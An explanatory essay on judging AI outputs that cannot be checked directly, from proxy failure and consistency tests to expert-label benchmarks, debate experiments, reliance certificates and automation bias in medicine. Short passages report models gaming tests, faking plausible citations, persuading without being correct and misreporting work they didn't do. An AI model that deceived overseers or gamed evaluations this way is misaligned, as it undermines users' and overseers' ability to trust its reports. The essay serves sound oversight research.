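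Nobody can run trials of a catastrophe caused by an AI model, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a chain of claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models with aims their developers didn't intend) low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If a method would give the result "low" whether or not the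 risk was low, that result adds little warrant, even when it is correct. The review also had limits, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

### Why good proxies fail

When the outcome is decades away, people usually measure a proxy, something observable that tends to go with it. A proxy can be accurate for years and then fail once people start making decisions based on it.

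In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them. A large American trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Extra beats had predicted death because a damaged heart causes both. Suppressing the beats didn't repair the damage, and the drugs added a new danger.

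Selection can also make a proxy unreliable, even if nobody interferes with its causes. Suppose a program scores 1,000 research proposals and is right about 990 of them. The other ten are worthless but get the highest scores because of a flaw in the scoring. Anyone who checked a random sample would find the program about 99% accurate, but a funder who paid for the top ten proposals would get nothing of value. A system that searches harder for high scores will find more of these worthless, high-scoring cases.

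Citations are a tempting proxy for the value of research. *TastyBench*, a test of whether models can predict which research will succeed, ranks papers by how fast they gain citations. It presents this as a decent measure of how much a paper helped its field, but notes that it favours practical improvements that many other papers can use. The measure may be good enough for describing past papers, but a laboratory that chose its projects by predicted citations would get more of whatever attracts citations, including fashionable topics.

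One safeguard is to keep a second proxy that nobody optimises. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimising, and the improvement carried over. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come from tricks that work on only one benchmark. The test wouldn't detect a flaw that all the benchmarks share, such as a model being able to recognise them as tests.

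The quality of the work is another proxy. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades the record of an AI system's investigation on six abilities, including whether it considered rival hypotheses, corrected its errors and stated the limits of its conclusion. The graders don't know which system did the work or whether the answer was right. A low grade is a useful warning because it can reveal that a conclusion lacks its stated support, for example when it rests on an analysis nobody ran. A high grade is less informative, because a careful investigation can start from a false assumption that everyone in the field shares, and a system trained to earn high grades may learn to list rival hypotheses without seriously considering them.

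### Answers that contradict each other

We can detect some errors without knowing the outcome. If a system gives a 30% chance that people will land on Mars by 2050 and a 25% chance that they will do so by 2060, at least one estimate is wrong, because every landing by 2050 is also a landing by 2060.

Inconsistent forecasts are also less accurate than they could be, whatever happens. Suppose a system gives 60% to a landing by 2050 and, asked separately, 60% to no landing by then. If people land, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. If they don't, the errors are 0.36 and 0.16. The total is 0.52 either way, whereas answering 50% to both questions would have given a total of 0.50. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that whenever a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability, another set obeys them and gets a better Brier score (the average squared error) in every possible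 case. So a user can know today that the system's forecasts for 2050 could be improved.

The user can't know which way to adjust the answers, though. A system that puts the chance of a landing at 95% and the chance of no landing at 5% would pass the test even if the true chance of a landing were 5%. Consistency tests are therefore best at exposing systems that make up a number each time they answer, and they can't expose a wrong view that a system holds steadily.

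Consistency tests also lose value if developers train models on them. A model can pass every test that compares a claim with its opposite by answering 50% each time. More varied tests would catch this, since three rival candidates can't each have a 50% chance of winning the same election, but a model could pass those too by learning to give consistent answers without learning anything about elections.

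### Agreement, and what judges expect of each other

If nobody can check an answer, several judges can at least give their opinions. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

q² + (1 − q)².

At q = 0.9 the judges agree 82% of the time. They agree just as often at q = 0.1, because two judges who are each wrong 90% of the time give the same answer as often as two who are each right 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the agreement therefore needs other evidence that the judges are better than chance. If the judges share the same training or read the same sources, they can agree far more often than the formula predicts without being any more accurate.

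In 2017 Dražen Prelec and colleagues published a way to get more information from a group by asking people both what they think and what they think others will say. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% say yes and 35% say no. The people who say yes expect most others to agree, while those who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect most others to get it wrong. So the group might predict, on average, that only 24% will say no. Because "no" is more popular than predicted, the method correctly picks it over the majority's answer.

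The method works when a minority knows something and knows that others don't. If everyone has the same misconception, no surprising answer appears. It can also favour an eccentric minority, for example if believers in a conspiracy theory know how unpopular it is.

In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a related method for forecasts, called reciprocal scoring. It rewards a group of forecasters for predicting the median answer of another skilled group working separately. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. Scoring doesn't depend on the outcome, so the organisers can pay for a forecast about 2100 this year. But a forecaster who knows that everyone relies on a textbook figure will score best by repeating it, even if she has found that it is wrong. The danger is greater with AI systems, because two copies of one model can predict each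 other's answers almost perfectly even when both are wrong.

### Can models judge research proposals?

Experts are the usual judges when nobody can recognise the right answer directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert judges to test whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from poor ones. AI systems will need to choose what to work on if they are to do much of this research. Many proposals concern risks from future systems that nobody can yet observe.

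Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. At first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For these pairs, they estimate that other researchers agree with the label of which proposal is better 77% of the time.

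The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range that chance could explain, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the results are too imprecise to rank the models.

Some of the errors had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

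### What expert labels can establish

Nobody carried out the proposals, so *TASTE* measures whether a model shares these researchers' preferences, not whether the preferred proposals would produce better research. A model that matched their preferences could replace some of their feedback, but its ability to pick valuable research would depend on theirs.

The formula for agreement gives a rough estimate that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, given 77% agreement and assuming that their errors are independent and they are better than chance. A model that always recognised the better proposal would then match only 87% of the labels, since the rest are wrong. A model that also copied the researchers' mistakes would match every label, so a very high score would be a reason to suspect imitation. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it was right about 64% of the time, and a score near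 50% would mean a model did no better than chance. So if the labels are mostly right, the low scores are evidence of poor judgement.

That condition is open to doubt. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Discussion may also have made the researchers' judgments more alike without making them more accurate. This can't explain all of the agreement, though, because Baig and colleagues checked each label against researchers from a different discussion pair.

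High agreement with experts can come from a fault in the test. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines a pilot benchmark in which experts had compared 250 pairs of designs and other creative work. The experts' choice was listed first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would have achieved that score. A program that used only a clue in the file names would have scored 91.2%. Shuffling the order and renaming the files would remove both problems, but someone would first have to check for them.

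Another standard is what researchers go on to publish. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the research literature as it stood in 2025, then compared them with papers published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper. This makes it unlikely that the mismatches were generally good ideas the researchers had overlooked. But that conclusion again depends on expert opinion, and the experts may favor approaches that are fashionable in their field.

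### An answer that nobody can refute

Checking one alleged mistake in an argument is often easier than judging the whole argument. A referee who could never verify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that the lemma on page 31 fails for the number 7.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a standard of correctness on this difference. It calls an answer "critique-resilient" if no critic from a given group of models can produce an objection that a judge upholds within a fixed limit on effort. Each objection must include something specific to check, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two passages. A critic can also object that the answer is too obscure to check within that limit, so a system can't win by writing something nobody understands.

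Marro and colleagues ranked eight models by having them answer each other's mathematics questions. The model that sets a question must also supply an answer, which the other models try to refute. If any of them succeeds, or shows that the question is ambiguous, the question is dropped. Otherwise another model answers it, and the model that set it looks for a mistake. Models not involved in the dispute then judge the objection, and people decide if those models are not unanimous. The rankings were stable and correlated well with ordinary benchmarks, even when weaker models replaced the human judges.

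An upheld objection proves an answer wrong if the judge is sound, but surviving criticism is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the critics refute 70% of the wrong ones. Then 12 wrong answers survive along with the 60 right ones, so a surviving answer is 83% likely to be right. That is a useful gain over 60%, but it depends on the critics' 70% success rate, which nobody can measure on questions whose answers are unknown. That rate probably falls as the systems that write the answers improve, because their remaining mistakes are subtler. Adding more critics would not help if they all miss the same mistakes.

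The method also needs questions on which errors can be clearly identified, as they can on many questions in mathematics and programming. A critic of a forecast for 2075 can point out a wrong statistic or a contradiction, but no counterexample exists yet, so the forecast may still be a guess even if no objection to it succeeds.

### When persuasion is all that can be measured

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, worries that where nobody can check whether an AI tool's answers are true, developers may end up optimising it to persuade. A company can count the mistakes of a tool that answers factual questions. If the tool gives advice about long-term strategy, the company can measure only whether customers found the advice convincing, and optimising for that may make bad advice more convincing too.

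*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives a formal version of the problem. A user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one case the study exists and the model has found it. In the other it doesn't exist and the model has invented a plausible result. A supervisor who sees only the text, and lacks the resources to look for the study, must give both answers the same reward. Mason and Anand prove that training on these rewards can't get the model to answer in the first case and abstain in the second. They add that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to "I don't know", which pushes the model towards inventing one.

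The proof covers only rewards for answers that take too much work to check, so training on questions that supervisors can check might still teach a habit of abstaining that carries over to the rest. Mason and Anand instead propose showing supervisors more than the text. In their tests, a measure of how widely the model's probability was spread over possible next tokens separated correct answers from fabrications with an AUC of 0.757. The measure helps but leaves many errors undetected, and it might stop working if developers trained models to score well on it.

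Experiments support the worry and suggest when it applies. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on rewards meant to reflect human approval. The models got better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but not at the tasks themselves. On questions about long texts, people became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer. In the same year, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposing answers about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

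Two things protected the judges in the second experiment: each persuader faced an opponent with an equal interest in exposing its mistakes, and software confirmed which quotations came from the story. Customers who buy strategic advice usually have neither protection.

### Questions with hidden answers

Both teams could measure persuasion because they knew the right answers and hid them from the judges. The same approach can test any of these substitutes. Before relying on a panel of critics for questions nobody can answer, we can check how often it is right on questions whose answers we know and the panel doesn't.

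Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tried a small version with a chemistry experiment. In separate conversations, she gave the free version of ChatGPT a correct set of laboratory results and five altered versions that each contained a deliberate error. When she asked it only to evaluate the results, the chatbot noticed three of the five errors. It found the other two after she told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

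The correct version was necessary because a system that always finds fault would have caught all five errors. On that version, the chatbot raised some speculative concerns but kept its correct calculation. The chatbot could also notice an error without fully repairing it. In one case, the quantities were on the wrong scale, and it calculated a yield as if the peroxide would run out first. It then noticed the problem with the units but kept that assumption, which was no longer true at the corrected scale. The study used one conversation per version and a single unblinded judge, so it can't provide error rates for chatbots, but a laboratory could copy the design with its own data.

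Questions usually stay open because they are hard, so a method's success on solved questions will tend to overstate its success on open ones. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than those a capable system makes on its own. Sorting the test questions by difficulty is a partial remedy. If a panel is right 95% of the time on easy questions, 90% on harder ones and 70% on the hardest, 90% is not a safe estimate for questions that are harder still. If it is right 90% of the time at every level, it is reasonable to expect about the same on slightly harder questions. The system must also be unable to tell which questions are tests, since it could otherwise behave well only on those.

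### The reliance certificate

None of this helps if there is no correct answer to hide. Vardi and Sedoc designed their "reliance certificate" for recommendations that have no correct answer. They use "warrant" more narrowly than usual, to mean how widely a recommendation remains supported as the details of the decision vary. Nobody can observe this directly, so the certificate estimates it from how a model's answers change.

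Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. The certificate tests the recommendation in four tiers, and it fails a tier if it reverses even once.

| Tier | What changes | Example | Category if the recommendation first reverses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The same question, ten more times | No Warrant |
| 1 | Only the presentation | "Tablet or laptop?", or "Which is worse?" | No Warrant |
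| 2 | The context becomes narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The context becomes broader or shifts | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. With No Warrant, the manager has no reason yet to follow the advice. With Conditional Warrant, she should find out which narrower case applies to her. With Basic Warrant, the advice holds for the decision she described but may not hold for a similar one.

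Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 everyday and professional choices, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the variations. GPT-5.6-Sol's recommendations got No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. The small Llama 3.1 model's got No Warrant on 81 and Strong Warrant on 15. Among models from the same company, the more capable ones got stronger certificates.

Vardi and Sedoc couldn't check these results against the true degree of warrant, so they looked for patterns that a good measure should produce. They first asked people whether a sample of 24 variations were what they were meant to be, and a majority agreed for 23 of them. They then tested 40 new questions that experts had already sorted into the four categories. The certificates rose in the expected order, with statistical support for five of six models. Exact matches with the experts' categories were less common, ranging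 from 30% for the weakest model to 60% for GPT-5.6-Sol, compared with about 25% for random assignment.

Stronger certificates also correlated with more agreement among people who answered the same 100 questions. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six models, and too weak to distinguish from chance for the small Llama model. It persisted after Vardi and Sedoc controlled for how long people took to answer, so the tendency of hard questions to divide people and confuse models doesn't fully explain it. Almost all of the correlation came from the first three tiers. Distinguishing Basic from Strong Warrant added no clear information for any model, though few recommendations fell into the Basic category.

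The certificate also measures something different from stated confidence. Two models claimed 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, but reversed their recommendations when the question was repeated or presented differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence in its answer on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but never changed it.

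### Stable but wrong

The main objection is that a recommendation can be stable and still be wrong. A model with a fixed prejudice against older applicants might recommend the younger candidate in every variation and earn Strong Warrant each time. Vardi and Sedoc raise this problem themselves with the example of a "stubborn" model that gives every recommendation the top category. They suggest testing models on a wide range of decisions before use and rejecting any that give nearly everything the same category. That would catch a model that was stubborn about everything, but not one with a single prejudice.

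There is some evidence that stability and good judgement go together. On the expert-sorted questions that had a preferred option, every recommendation rated above No Warrant was the option the experts preferred. But there were only 30 of these questions, and experts can share a model's prejudice. Agreement among ordinary people is weaker evidence, because a popular misconception would produce both a stable model and a united public. People were also almost evenly split on a question that has a factual answer, whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person.

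The certificate draws on philosophical theories by Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, which require that a belief could not easily have been false, meaning that it would remain true in nearby circumstances. The certificate checks only whether the model would give the same answer in those circumstances. This check meets the theories' requirement only if the model's answers depend on the relevant facts.

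Someone could check part of that by adding facts that ought to overturn the recommendation, much as Zhang and Li reversed the evidence in their biology files, as well as varying details that should not affect it. If the older applicant now has twenty years of relevant experience and excellent references, and the younger one has neither, a model that still recommends the younger one is not weighing the candidates. People can often agree on such one-sided cases even when they disagree about the original choice. A model that changes its recommendation in a one-sided case may still be prejudiced in close ones, so the manager should also swap the two applicants' ages and change nothing else.

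## When may someone rely on a report they cannot check?

A woman whose mammogram is reported as "normal" by software can't read the X-ray herself, and she gets no log of the software's work to inspect. If a radiologist had written the report instead, she would be relying on the radiologist's word, which philosophers call testimony. They disagree about whether an AI system can give testimony, and this matters to her because their answers have different implications for who is accountable for an error.

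### Is an AI report testimony?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and those who interact with it can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still can't be sanctioned. Sanctions matter on this view because assertion is a social practice with rules. For example, a colleague who keeps making false claims loses people's trust and perhaps her job. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, similarly ties testimony to staking some reputation on a claim.

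If this is right, the software hasn't told the woman anything. But people can use AI systems to make "proxy assertions" for them. If her clinic sends her the report as its own finding, the clinic has arguably made the assertion and must answer for it. Nobody has vouched for the report if no person or institution adopts it.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that nobody can hold a machine responsible for its claims, so its output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. In his example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to flee, because the child doesn't grasp what the words mean.

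This seems too strong. Tree rings can justify a belief about a tree's age, though nobody is accountable for them. And if the two-year-old had said "fire" ten times and there had been smoke every time, the parents should go and look. A reliabilist would say the same about software with a good record. Accountability still helps, because people who face consequences for errors have a reason to prevent them, and anyone harmed has someone to turn to.

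Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a category between a person's testimony and an instrument's reading. An output counts as "AI-testimony" if it states or implies a claim, if an AI system generated and delivered it with no person directly involved, and if receiving it feels much like hearing the claim from a person. A recorded station announcement doesn't qualify because no AI system composed it. A text message read aloud by a phone doesn't qualify either, because it is the sender's testimony. Responsibility for errors falls on the people and institutions behind the system, but Freiman leaves open how to divide it among them. The third condition concerns only how people receive a report, so a false report can meet it as well as a true one.

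The remaining view treats the report as an instrument reading. Freiman quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who wrote that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but not the computer. On this view, the maker would answer for a faulty mammogram program, and the clinic would answer for using it on a scanner it wasn't built for. This works well for software with one job but is harder to apply to a chatbot, which will answer almost any question and has no marked range to show where its competence ends. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that in practice people treat AI systems as informants, whose statements they engage with, and not as thermometers, though this doesn't show that people are justified in doing so.

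Under all these views, only people or institutions answer for errors. In medicine, it is often the doctor. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the American state medical boards that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how this responsibility puts doctors in a bind. They may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring a correct recommendation if they reject it. A doctor's signature shows the patient who may be liable, but it makes the report more believable only if the doctor can tell good reports from bad ones.

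### When to act and when to check

Whoever is to blame, the reader still has to decide what to do. Suppose acting on a conclusion brings a gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, and that doing nothing brings neither. If the conclusion has probability p of being right, acting is worth on average

pG − (1 − p)L.

If a report has probability p of being correct, and someone who relies on it gains G if it is correct and loses L if it is wrong, their expected gain is pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(G + L). Kalai and colleagues used the same reasoning to set the penalties they proposed for wrong answers.

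If a conclusion is right with probability p, and acting on it gains G when it is right and loses L when it is wrong, then a perfect check lets the reader act only when it is right, which is worth pG on average. A reader who would have acted without the check avoids an average loss of (1 − p)L, so the check is worth buying if it costs less than that.

In one invented case, a chatbot tells a tourist that a museum is open on Mondays. In another, an AI system tells a homeowner that her roof can carry solar panels.

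| | Museum | Roof |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the report is right | £20 | £5,000 |
| Loss if it is wrong | £10 | £500,000 |
| Probability needed to act | 33% | 99.0% |
| Probability that the report is right | 90% | 99.5% |
| Most that a perfect check is worth | £1 | £2,500 |

The tourist should go, and shouldn't spend more than a minute or so checking first. The homeowner would also come out ahead on average by acting on the report alone, but she would be foolish not to pay an engineer £600 to look at the roof. If the report had only a 98% chance of being right, she shouldn't act on it unchecked. A perfect check would then be worth 98% of £5,000, or £4,900, because if it confirmed the report, she could go ahead with a project she would otherwise have to drop.

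Under this rule, the homeowner also has to know much more about the system than the tourist does. The tourist needs only a rough idea that the chatbot is right more than a third of the time, while the homeowner has to know whether the system is right 98% or 99.5% of the time. Showing that it is wrong about fewer than one roof in 200 would take about 600 comparable roofs without an error. When the stakes are high, a direct check is therefore often easier to get than a good enough track record.

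### How often do experts notice the errors?

No real check is perfect, including the usual one, expert review of the output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, spotting 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off. They rarely revised their own ratings, so missing an error didn't necessarily mean adopting it.

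If the engineer were no better than this, catching 44% of errors would save the homeowner £1,100 on average, and wrongly rejecting 10% of good roofs would cost her about £500. The check would then be worth about £600 to her instead of £2,500.

Results in medicine are mostly no better. Ashoo asks whether physicians can still verify AI output and relies mainly on two studies from 2026. The first, in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested whether junior clinicians in simulated encounters would notice false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. By Ashoo's account, the clinicians noticed 15.8% of the false statements, 13% of the clinicians noticed none, and they did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

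The second was a randomised trial in *NEJM AI* with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions in three of the cases. According to Ashoo, this group scored 76% and the other group 90%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group given errors averaged about 62% on the other three. That average includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

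The trial supports the claim that trained physicians can still be misled. Ashoo also reports that the training made no difference, but the trial can't show this because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, leaving no untrained group for comparison.

Sánchez reviews two experiments with people who read mammograms. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. In the other experiment, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without real AI prompts. On cancers the software had missed, their median sensitivity was 71%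 without the prompts and 39% with them, so the absence of a warning can mislead too. Both experiments contained far more errors than a clinic would normally see, and no patient depended on the answers.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians with GPT-4 may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

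Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason is that a clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said. Even there, omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a matching pattern across studies of automation. People defer more to an output when it is harder to corroborate independently, which makes their approval weaker evidence that the output is correct.

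A warning about which reports to doubt may help people decide when to rely on them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, but only the traffic light could have shown the physicians which recommendations to doubt.

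### Why reliance outgrows its grounds

People who use a system every day can form a misleading impression of it even if they remember every result correctly. A program might save its user £1 each time it is right but make an error costing £2,000 once in 1,000 uses. On average, relying on it loses about £1 per use. But after 200 uses, 82% of its users will have seen no such error and will be £200 better off, so they will naturally check less than they did at first. From 200 uses without an error, they can conclude only that these errors occur in fewer than about 1.5% of uses, so they could still lose a great deal of money by relying on the program.

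Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have grounds to rely on it. They suggest that people rely on a system more as it repeatedly gives them satisfactory results, and that severe failures are too rare to correct this, so the gap may first become visible in a high-stakes case. They only sketch this mechanism and don't measure it.

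An error that nobody checks usually looks like a success, so the less people check a system, the better its record appears and the less reason they see to check it. A doctor who stops comparing an AI summary with the patient's file, for example, will stop finding mistakes in the summaries.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well the model performs across a population. They can notice a false alert, but the model gives them no sign when it misses a case.

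### What a report can contain

If experts miss many errors and users misjudge the record, much depends on what the report contains. A good report makes checking easier, and sometimes makes it possible for someone who couldn't have judged the conclusion directly.

If the system has seen only the building's drawings, for example, "your roof can carry the panels" is stronger than its evidence. The drawings would support something like "rafters of the size and spacing shown can carry this load if they are sound". Li describes several ways to make an excessive claim match the evidence, including collecting more evidence, weakening the claim, narrowing the conditions it covers, or changing its status from, say, established to possible. The homeowner still can't check the engineering, but she knows from the narrower claim what to look for. The conclusion fails if the rafters are rotten or thinner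 than in the drawings, which a builder can check in an hour with a tape measure and a torch.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that AI agents should be able to provide an audit trail on request, covering the evidence, the tools they used and how they vetted their sources. Agents should also show how much weight they gave to conflicting evidence and state the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. The authors compare the result to the methods section of a scientific paper. The trail must be accurate, but a model's own account of its reasoning often isn't. Since agents also report work they didn't do, the trail should come from software they can't alter.

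The homeowner also needs to know how the developers tested the system. An error rate measured on modern houses is weak evidence of how often the system will be wrong about a Victorian terrace, and one measured on last year's version may not apply to this year's.

Sources help a reader check a report, but a long list of them can make checking look easier than it is. Ashoo divides the verification of a medical answer into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, that the system has interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all of them together and suits the patient. Citations make the first step quick, but the last can require the doctor to rebuild the whole argument, in which case it is unclear how much work the system has saved. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact supporting passages, displaying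 conflicting sources and marking which statements are evidence and which are inference. A doctor with little time could then at least concentrate on checking the inferences.

Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping a clinician tell correct output from incorrect output. Developers can test whether an explanation helps by planting errors and comparing how many errors readers catch with and without it.

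*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, describes interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists about what they would need in order to trust AI agents with their own studies. Several already checked AI answers against the original publications. The interviews suggest that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. Ai2 groups the concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Some of these have little to do with whether a conclusion is true. For example, an agent that reads confidential patient files without permission may reach a correct conclusion that the researcher still can't use. The 17 scientists came from Ai2's existing network and can't represent science as a whole, but their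 requirements are specific enough for developers to build tests around. Ai2 hopes to do this with scientists' help.

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) sets a stricter condition for claims that could seriously harm someone. Suppose a citizen asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that reliability alone doesn't entitle the chatbot to answer yes or no, and that the answer also needs a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Requiring a certificate would be excessive for a question about museum opening hours, but it makes sense here because the accused has the motive and the knowledge to expose a mistake, and can do so only if the grounds are public.

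Most readers will never open such a record, and the woman with the mammogram report probably won't either. It can still protect her if other people use it, for example if an auditor re-examines a random sample of "normal" reports and publishes the error rate, but not if everyone assumes that someone else has looked.

### Will anyone still be able to check?

All of this needs people who can recognise an error, and relying on AI may leave fewer of them. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can point out growths that may turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, in procedures done without the software. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as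 an early signal, since differences in the patients or the season could also explain the fall, and three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

Some scientists already worry about this in their own work. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing.

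The usual reply is that everyone already depends on experts. Marchal and colleagues cite the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that no one has the time or ability to master every subject, so people must rely on others for most of what they know. A cardiologist relies on a pathologist's report about a tissue sample, and both depend on others to build the microscope. Losing a skill can also be harmless. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, for example, and this has not made bridges worse.

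That reply justifies an individual's reliance better than a whole profession's. The cardiologist can defer to the pathologist partly because other pathologists would notice if she were often wrong. If all pathologists depended on the same program, their agreement with it would no longer be evidence that it was right. Kasneci and Kasneci worry about failures of this kind, which make later failures harder to catch.

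Which skills are worth keeping depends on what other checks exist. A cancer registry can reveal that a screening programme is missing more cancers than before, even if no radiologist could have spotted them on the scans. But that takes years, and only someone who can read scans can decide whether a particular cancer was visible on the earlier one. Colonoscopy has no quicker check either, because nobody records a growth that both the doctor and the software miss. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform without AI. A clinic could do this by switching the software off for a random tenth of procedures, which would keep the skill in use and show whether it was declining. Doctors might then miss growths that the software would have found, so a second doctor should be in the room for those procedures.
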